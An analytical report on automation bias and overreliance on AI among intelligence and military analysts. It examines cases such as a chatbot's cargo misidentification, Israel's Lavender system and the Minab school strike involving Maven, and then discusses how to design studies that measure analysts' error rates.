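Intelligence agencies seldom publish tests of how their analysts use AI. Most of what outsiders know about daily practice comes from interviews, leaks, and investigations after something has gone wrong.

### What intelligence professionals remember

*Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Dorton, 2022) draws on 30 incidents in which people in intelligence work gained or lost trust in an AI system. Dorton and Harper had collected the incidents for an earlier study using the critical incident technique, in which people recount a particular event instead of giving general opinions. The study apparently had 29 participants, since one described two incidents. The participants had worked in various intelligence disciplines across the US military and intelligence agencies. Trust changed most often because of the AI's performance and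 how well people could understand its outputs.

Dorton reanalysed the incidents for cases where other people's dealings with an AI had affected the participant's trust in it, and found 27. In ten, trust depended on whether users or subject experts had helped to develop the system, and in seven, on the quality of the data that others had prepared. One participant distrusted a model because the analysts who labelled its training data could not answer "I don't know" or record how confident they were. That seems a good reason for distrust, since the model would have been trained on guesses as if they were facts.

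Some distrust was mistaken. One participant recalled analysts at another organization saying that an AI output must be inaccurate when it was accurate.

Other participants described overreliance, including two incidents in which colleagues had come to depend on an AI and could no longer recognize its errors. One participant said that the specialists who were supposed to check the AI no longer had to think critically and "aren't able to pick out errors". Another participant's team took a month or longer to reach an answer, which it gave as a range. By then, other people had "already latched on to the AI output", a single number, and had to tell their bosses that it was wrong. The team's readers, rather than its analysts, had accepted the number because it arrived first and looked more precise. An agency that studied only its analysts' decisions would miss this kind of error.

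A third participant did not know whether the AI had missed something or a person had disregarded its flag. An omission error and the rejection of a correct alert can look the same afterward unless the agency records what the software displayed.

These incidents show that both distrust and overreliance occur among intelligence professionals, but not how common either is. Participants could not report relying on a wrong output if they never found out it was wrong. Dorton also studied the influence of other people, so the analysis reveals little about participants' own mistakes.

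### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command circulated a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. The military prepared to board the ship, but shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen revealed the incident on CNN in September, and ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) summarizes their account.

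The public has no documents to check this against. Four anonymous sources told CNN that armed personnel were preparing to board and that aircraft were already in the air. One of the people CNN spoke to called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". The claim about war is a judgment about what China would have done. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. Many other outlets have since repeated CNN's account without independently confirming it.

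Someone could have caught the mistake at several points:

| What happened | Possible check | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst entered information about the cargo manifest into a chatbot | Look up the material or ask a weapons specialist | No account mentions such a check |
| The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and identified the cargo | Open the sources behind the identification | Unknown whether the analyst did so |
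| The analyst used AI again to put the findings into the standard report format | State that a chatbot had identified the cargo | Officials seem to have discovered this only later |
| The analyst circulated the report | Ask a second analyst, or the Pacific command that had supplied the information, to review it | Unknown whether anyone did |
| The military prepared to intercept the ship | Ask for the underlying evidence before sending aircraft | Preparations continued until aircraft were airborne |
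| The operation was about to begin | Examine the report again | Officials found the error |

The second use of AI added no evidence, but it made the chatbot's answer look like a document that military decision-makers are used to trusting. If they did not know that a chatbot had identified the cargo, they thought they were relying on a colleague's work, and a warning about trusting AI would not have helped them. A line stating the source of the identification might have prompted someone to ask for the manifest. NGA already labels some of its products as machine-generated. Such a label could lose its effect if it appeared on nearly every report, much as the word "Verify" after every instruction made no difference to Skitka's students.

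Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, considers the incident a textbook example of automation bias. It was certainly a commission error, but whether it was automation bias depends on what the analyst could have checked. A short search might have exposed the mistake if the manifest named a common industrial material. If the manifest gave only a vague description, an analyst working without AI might have made the same guess.

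Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers failed to question their sources long before AI. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data came from. Her claim is plausible, but testing it would require knowing how often analysts circulated false reports before they had chatbots.

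Why officials took a second look is also unclear. If they examine every report before an operation of this kind, the military has a working final check, though a very late one. If they looked again only because one person happened to get suspicious, the next false report could get through.

### Lavender

The Israeli military used a system called Lavender in Gaza. Keating cites the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine*, which reported that early in the war, personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's choice of targets, despite evidence that as many as 10% of its identifications were wrong. The Israeli military denied in 2024 that it used AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

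The two sides disagree about both what the software did and how carefully people reviewed its output. The military's rules are not evidence that analysts followed them, especially in a fast campaign, and accounts from some of the people involved cannot show how every unit worked.

An investigator could not tell from approval rates alone whether reviewers showed automation bias, because careful and careless reviewers can approve the same share of targets. The investigator would also need to know which identifications were wrong, which ones the reviewers rejected, and what evidence they could see.

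### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Preliminary findings pointed to an American strike. By September, the US military had not formally accepted responsibility, although the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the American campaign, had testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

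The Pentagon had not released its investigation by mid-October. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that officials planned to hold it until after the November 3 election at the earliest. According to Bloomberg, the investigators blame flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and overreliance on AI. Of these causes, only overreliance on AI could be automation bias.

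#### An outdated record

The best public evidence is satellite imagery of the school building, which had once been part of an Iranian naval base. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) describes images that show a wall between the building and the base by 2015, new entrances by early 2016 and a play area by 2017. A United Nations fact-finding mission later concluded that the school was "clearly identifiable", but the US State Department did not consider that finding credible.

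US records did not reflect the change. In 2019, an analyst noticed that the site looked different and recorded this in a digital tool, but the tool was not linked to the database the military uses to develop targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on reporting by the *Los Angeles Times*, adds that the central database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late.

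A planner in 1995 who looked up a building in an outdated database would have made the same mistake without AI. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, blames the people who compile target lists, citing former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, and argues that a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have prevented the strike.

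Accounts differ even about what the military thought it was hitting. One person told the *Post* that the building was on the list as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot in the same area and was not sure whether officials had confused the two.

#### Warnings ignored and warnings expected

Some of the evidence points away from automation bias. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of them said that commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the Minab school strike. Cohen repeats this account in CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The warnings were part of the Pentagon's platform for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored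 intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

If this account is right, the software's warning was correct and people overrode it. They seem to have done so because they were in a hurry, not because they distrusted the software. They may also have had little reason to notice the school's warning if hundreds of records carried the same one.

The evidence for automation bias comes mainly from Bloomberg's September investigation, which Kalinin (2026) summarizes in Russian in *Провал разведки и технологий* ("A failure of intelligence and technology"). Officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that some CENTCOM staff had expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself. It did not do so for the school. Staff who took the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the record was sound would have been in the same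 position as an analyst who assumes that an image without boxes is empty.

But nobody has established publicly that the staff with this expectation reviewed the school, or that they skipped a check because of it. Military staff have an interest in sharing the blame with a contractor, and Palantir, Maven's developer, has an interest in avoiding it. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

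CNN's sources say people ignored warnings, while Bloomberg's describe staff waiting for warnings that never came. These accounts could both be true. A database can flag a record as old from its date alone, but detecting that a former naval building now has a playground requires comparing the record with other information, which some staff apparently thought Maven would do. Commanders who ignore alerts need a rule that stops a strike until someone has rechecked the record, whereas staff who expect too much of Maven need to know what it does not check.

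#### What Maven did

Maven played a large part in the campaign as a whole. The *Post* reports that it suggested targets, ranked them by importance and issued coordinates. Claude, Anthropic's LLM, worked with it. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude helps to identify points of interest but does not create targets directly.

It is unknown whether Maven suggested the school. The United States had been compiling Iranian targets for decades, and a former senior defense official told the *Post* that the site was probably already on a list. Planners also added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, and it is not clear whether the school was among them.

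Albergotti describes a review that people would normally carry out 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they noticed an anomaly, they would request a computer-vision comparison of satellite images to find changes. The software might well have detected the new walls, but it would be used only if someone had already noticed an anomaly. It is unclear whether anyone requested such a comparison for the school.

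Maven could also have contributed by making a very fast campaign possible, even if nobody trusted it too much. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), another summary of the Bloomberg investigation, reports that Maven helped staff do target-list work in minutes instead of hours. Meanwhile, the Pentagon had cut CENTCOM's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site. That one person would have needed about 167 hours to spend ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets.

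| Explanation | Evidence | Would it be automation bias? |
|---|---|---|
| The target record was out of date | Satellite images show that the site had changed; officials describe the record | No, because the same record could mislead people working without AI |
| Commanders bypassed warnings | Anonymous sources who spoke to CNN | No, because they overrode a correct warning |
| Staff expected Maven to catch bad data | Anonymous officials who spoke to Bloomberg | Yes, if this led them to skip a check they could have made |
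| Planners had too little time | The number of targets and the staff cuts | Not by itself |

The explanations in the table can all be true at once, although Albergotti's article has a headline blaming humans and Erfan's has one blaming AI. The text of Erfan's article also lists outdated intelligence and the loss of civilian-harm staff alongside overreliance on AI. The outdated record is the best-supported cause, and undue reliance on Maven is a plausible contributing cause.

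#### Changes to Maven

CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, also drawing on Bloomberg, reports that Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts determine whether a building is in civilian use. It still cannot correct the military's main databases.

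These changes should catch some outdated records, but they also give reviewers more reason to feel reassured when Maven flags nothing. Suppose 20 of 1,000 targets have outdated records, and reviewers find 10 of them before the upgrade. If the upgraded software flags 15 and reviewers stop looking for others, 5 are missed instead of 10. If it flags only 8, 12 are missed, and the upgrade has made things worse. The military therefore needs to know whether Maven catches more outdated records than reviewers used to, and whether reviewers still check the targets it does not flag.

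### Why incidents cannot give an error rate

An error rate for the Iran campaign calculated from public figures would be almost meaningless. The *Post* reports that US forces had hit 5,500 targets by March 11, and one known mistake in 5,500 is about 0.02%. But there may have been other mistakes, and nobody outside the military knows how many of the targets came from Maven. These figures also can't be used to calculate the wrong-advice acceptance rate, because the number of wrong outputs from Maven is unknown.

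The software's accuracy does not provide the missing number either. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly and human analysts 84%. Those figures are old and measure only object recognition in images. An outdated database entry can lead to a strike on a school even if the software recognizes every object correctly.

Known incidents are also an unrepresentative sample. The public learned of the Chinese ship after the military had sent up aircraft, and of the school after missiles had killed children. A false AI-assisted report that nobody acted on would probably have stayed secret, along with any number of accurate ones. Even a serious error that comes to light says little about how careful analysts usually are. In this invented example, one in 50 of the false reports that analysts circulate reaches the press:

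| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted reports | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Reports for which the AI gave a wrong answer | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wrong answers that analysts accepted | 50 (50%) | 50 (5%) |
| False reports that reached the press | 1 | 1 |

Unit A accepts wrong answers ten times as readily as Unit B, but a newspaper reader would see one scandal at each.

Investigations have a related weakness. Investigators who look for overreliance on a machine after a disaster may find it. But staff may have relied on Maven in the same way for hundreds of other targets whose records were correct, and no one has a reason to investigate those. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether the reliance was unusual or was normal practice applied to an incorrect record.

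Secrecy can also keep the evidence from people inside the military. According to Cohen's sources, CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews about the Minab strike, although the information could have helped commanders who were still choosing targets. The sources also said the military had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official replied that the internal investigation was meant to replace that review.

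An agency could get a much better estimate from its own files. It could draw 400 AI-assisted reports at random and have analysts recheck them from the original sources, without seeing the AI's answers. If 8 were false, the error rate would be 2%, with an uncertainty range of about 1% to 4%. To calculate how often analysts accept wrong answers, the agency would also have to save the AI's original answers, including those the analysts corrected before anyone else saw them.

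## Whether laboratory findings apply to working analysts

Until agencies publish such audits, estimates of how often analysts accept a machine's mistakes have to come mainly from experiments on people who aren't analysts. Analysts' work differs from most of those experiments in at least eight ways, and each could raise or lower analysts' error rate.

| Difference | How it could reduce analysts' errors | How it could increase them |
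|---|---|---|
| Participants | Analysts know the targets and can recognize a wrong label | They may judge quickly from experience and feel too sure |
| Incentives | A false report can get people killed | The agency may reward speed |
| Base rate | Most flags are false, so analysts learn to doubt them | Unflagged targets are so rare that searching for them seems pointless |
| Months of use | Analysts learn which mistakes the software tends to make | Long runs of correct outputs give them less reason to check |
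| Other sources | A second image or an intercept can expose a wrong label | A second source may repeat the same mistake |
| Review by colleagues | A colleague may reject a false report | Each may count on the other to check |
| Outcome feedback | Analysts sometimes learn that a report was false | They seldom learn what they missed |
| An adversary | Analysts who expect deception may check more | Decoys and camouflage can fool both the software and the analyst |

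### More protection against false reports than against misses

Review, other sources and feedback mostly prevent commission errors. A colleague can question a reported launcher, and a second image can show that it is a truck, but reviewers can't question a launcher that was never reported. Gastelum and colleagues expect the same in nuclear safeguards. An inspector who is unsure about a false detection will probably ask a colleague or a technical expert, who can help dismiss it. Missed targets may be harder to correct this way.

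Suppose an analyst in the invented satellite search accepts all 45 correct flags and 30 of the 95 false ones, and finds none of the five unflagged launchers. A reviewer then rejects 20 of the false reports and two of the correct ones. False reports fall from 30 to 10, but missed launchers rise from five to seven.

Experiments in which people work alone may therefore overstate how many wrong detections would reach a finished report. They could easily understate misses, because targets are usually much more common in the laboratory. In Sandia's letter searches with boxes, 60% of the images contained a T. Speed and colleagues report that only 0.0005% of the bags that US airport screeners examined in 2018 contained guns. A screener who checked 1,000 bags a day would see a gun about once every 200 working days.

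Even experiments with professionals often leave out the consequences of a mistake. Stites and colleagues told the professional document classifiers in their study that nobody would mark or release a document because of their answers. The classifiers were also new to the software and might have learned with practice when to trust it. In their normal work, they could have consulted colleagues when unsure.

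Laboratory results are probably too optimistic because the experiments have no adversary. Researchers usually plant a mixture of easy and hard errors and report the average. In the experiment with company reports, people caught about 80% of some kinds of error but only 31% of the hardest kind. An enemy who understood the software would try to cause only the errors that are hardest to catch.

### Experts doing realistic tasks

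In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) try to explain why some studies find automation bias and others do not. They suggest that much of the bias comes from participants who have no reason to review the AI's advice properly, such as online workers paid to finish many tasks quickly.

They count nine studies with automation bias and four without. However, the list of nine includes one study twice, and their breakdown by type of participant adds two studies that are not on the list. That makes ten different studies with bias:

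| Participants and task | Found bias | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers with no stake in the task | 5 | 0 |
| Experts doing a task unlike their own work | 2 | 0 |
| Experts doing a realistic task | 3 | 4 |

All four studies that found no bias used experts and realistic tasks, and Ziadeh and Knoche describe the evidence of bias in the other three such studies as much weaker. This is encouraging, but it rests on only seven studies. If four studies were picked at random from the 14, all four would come from those seven about 3.5% of the time (35 of 1,001 possible combinations). Ziadeh and Knoche also arrived at their explanation after seeing the results, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

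A more serious problem is that the counts treat a study that found no bias as if it had shown there was none. Studies of experts tend to be small because experts are hard to recruit, and small studies often miss real effects. The same pattern could appear even if experts were as biased as everyone else. Ziadeh and Knoche do not compare the size of the bias across studies, which would be a better test.

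The type of task may also have contributed. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that people lean on AI more when they have to predict the future, such as whether a criminal will reoffend, and cite four studies that found bias as examples. All four used online workers, so part of the apparent difference between workers and experts could come from the difficulty of the task. An analyst identifying a vehicle is judging something that already exists. But the survey also says that searching through images or text is tiring and that tired people may look only at what the AI has highlighted, which is a concern for imagery work.

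Five of the seven studies of experts doing realistic tasks are about medicine, and none is about intelligence. Of all 41 papers in the survey, only 12 tested a system with the experts it was meant for.

### Realistic pictures, unsuitable participants

A more realistic task does not always make an experiment a better guide to how experts behave. Divis and colleagues found that a simulated model had different effects in Sandia's letter and cooling-tower tasks.

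In *User Performance Differences in Domain-General and Domain-Specific Interactions with ML*, Gastelum, Divis and colleagues (2021) report that the model's output raised accuracy in the letter search, both on images with a target and on images without one, but lowered accuracy in the tower task on images without a tower. False boxes seem to be part of the reason. In *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, Gastelum and colleagues report that false boxes from a model with 80% accuracy did measurable harm in the tower task but not in the letter search. An agency that had tested only the letter search would have underestimated this harm.

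Oddly, people in the tower task seemed to cope better than those in the letter search when the model missed the target and boxed something else. But in both tasks, anyone who mistook the boxed object for a target was still marked correct if there was a real one elsewhere in the image. If novices were more willing to accept the boxes in the tower task, that would explain both this result and the harm from false boxes.

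Novices were a poor guide to how experts performed on the tower task. In their final report, Gastelum and colleagues conclude that the letter search had similar implications to the tower task when experts did the tower task, but that novices performed considerably differently, and worse, on the towers. Only a few experts took part, so the similarity is tentative. Still, an agency that cannot recruit analysts might learn more from asking students to find letters than from asking them to identify launchers, because students already know what the letters look like.

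### When professionals are more biased

Analysts are not necessarily less biased than students. In *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making*, Reyna, Chick and colleagues (2014) gave intelligence agents, students and other adults 30 choices between a sure outcome and a gamble. They worded the outcomes as either gains or losses to test for a framing effect, which is a change in people's choices caused by the wording.

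In one problem, a disease threatens 600 people. In the first version, people choose between saving 200 for certain and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. In the second, they choose between 400 deaths for certain and a gamble with a one-in-three chance that nobody dies and a two-in-three chance that all 600 do. The two versions describe the same outcomes, but people tend to choose the certain option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths. The wording influenced the agents more than the students, and the agents were also more confident in their choices.

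Reyna and colleagues attribute the agents' greater bias to experience. Experts learn to respond to the gist of a situation, such as "some people will certainly live", and pay less attention to the exact numbers. This usually helps them, but it makes them more sensitive to wording. They tested this explanation by changing the experiment in a way they predicted would increase the students' bias, and the students then looked as biased as the agents.

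The group of professionals was small and may have included few analysts. *Intelligence agents more prone to irrational decision making than students* (Jarrett, 2013) reports that it had 36 members, 77% of them special agents and the rest officers or administrative staff. Some researchers also question whether the two wordings mean the same thing. For example, a reader could take "200 people saved" to mean at least 200.

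Reyna, Roue and colleagues (2025), in *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased*, reply that people who treat the wordings as equivalent still show the effect. The researchers also tested 259 certified public accountants and 648 students. The accountants showed framing effects too, and their professional knowledge did not specially protect them on a business problem. This larger study supports the view that expertise does not remove the bias, but it does not replicate the finding that intelligence agents are more biased than students.

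Neither study involved advice from a machine, so neither shows that analysts accept more wrong outputs. But the explanation could apply to imagery. An analyst who has often seen launchers hidden in quarries might accept a machine's "launcher" label for a long vehicle in a quarry because it matches what they have seen before, while a novice might check the vehicle's length against a guide.

### How many decisions a study needs

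Testing analysts directly would settle more than comparing other groups, but it takes many decisions. In the West Point experiment, Kahn and colleagues estimated that members of the public followed wrong advice about 18% of the time and cadets about 8%. Suppose a researcher wants to detect a difference of that size between analysts with and without special training. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false positive if it does not. The number of wrong-advice decisions needed in each group is:

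n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.18, p₂ is 0.08, and p̄ is their average, 0.13. The first term in the square brackets is about 0.93 and the second is about 0.40, so n is about 1.33² ÷ 0.01, which gives 176 with unrounded figures.

That assumes independent decisions. If each analyst makes several, the decisions are related, because some people are more trusting than others. With m decisions from each analyst and a correlation of ρ between any two by the same person, the researcher has to multiply 176 by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The table gives the number of analysts needed in each group:

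| Wrong outputs each analyst sees | If ρ = 0.1 | If ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 176 | 176 |
| 5 | 50 | 78 |
| 10 | 34 | 66 |
| 20 | 26 | 59 |

Beyond some point, showing each analyst more wrong outputs does little to reduce the number of analysts the study needs. Even with unlimited wrong outputs, it would need at least 18 analysts per group if ρ were 0.1 and at least 53 if ρ were 0.3.

A study needs more reviews when machine errors are rare. If the software is wrong on 5% of detections, an analyst has to review 200 to see ten errors. With two groups of 34 analysts, that makes 13,600 reviews, or about 227 hours of work at a minute each.

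A small study would give a very imprecise estimate. If 12 analysts each saw two wrong outputs and together accepted four of the 24, the acceptance rate would be 17%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 36%, even if every decision were independent. That result would be consistent both with analysts resisting wrong advice as well as the cadets did and with analysts accepting it twice as often as the public did.

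### A better test

The most useful study would measure both omission and commission errors among serving analysts. The West Point experiment could measure only commission errors, because participants could not reconsider an answer without first receiving advice. Kahn and colleagues recommend testing people from other ranks, other branches and later career stages.

Omission errors would determine the size of the study because analysts would have few chances to make them. In the invented satellite search, 1,000 scenes produce 95 false flags but only five unflagged launchers. Each analyst would have to read 2,000 scenes with the software to encounter ten unflagged launchers. At 30 seconds per scene, that would take about 17 hours.

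An agency could prepare 4,000 scenes from a field exercise in which a friendly unit hides real launchers, puts out decoys and tries to fool the detection software. If the software made too few mistakes, the researchers could alter some of its outputs. They would randomly assign analysts to two groups. One group would read 2,000 of the scenes with the software and the remaining 2,000 without it, and the other group would do the reverse. Every scene would then be read both with and without the software, so differences in difficulty between scenes could not explain the results, as they might have in the Scud experiment. Half of each group should start without the software, in case habits formed with it carry over.

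Analysts should read the scenes over several weeks as part of their normal queue, with their usual sources and colleagues. The researchers would record each analyst's own decision as well as the final report, to see how many errors review removes. Repeating the study with new scenes six months later would show whether the analysts had learned the software's weaknesses or stopped checking it.

The results might look like these invented figures:

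| | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged launchers found | 95% | 80% |
| Unflagged launchers found | 25% | 45% |
| False flags reported as launchers | 20% | 12% |
| Other empty scenes reported as launchers | 3% | 8% |

Per 1,000 scenes, analysts with the software would find about 44 of the 50 launchers and make 45 false reports. Without it, they would find about 38 and make 80 false reports. The software would therefore be worth using, even though it would lead analysts to miss one launcher they would otherwise have found and to make about eight more false reports on the scenes it wrongly flagged. The agency could then look for a way to prevent those errors without losing the benefits.

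A study of working analysts would be hard to organize. Speed and colleagues wanted security professionals for their perimeter simulation but could recruit only from Sandia's general staff. They recommend a pilot study before taking up professionals' limited time. Former analysts would be suitable participants for a pilot.

Secrecy could also limit what outsiders learn from the results. Stites and colleagues could not release their classifiers' accuracy and published only percentage changes from unaided work. A 25% drop could mean a fall from 80% to 60% or from 40% to 30%. If an agency can publish only relative changes, it should at least include the number of analysts, the number of wrong outputs each saw, and the range of uncertainty.
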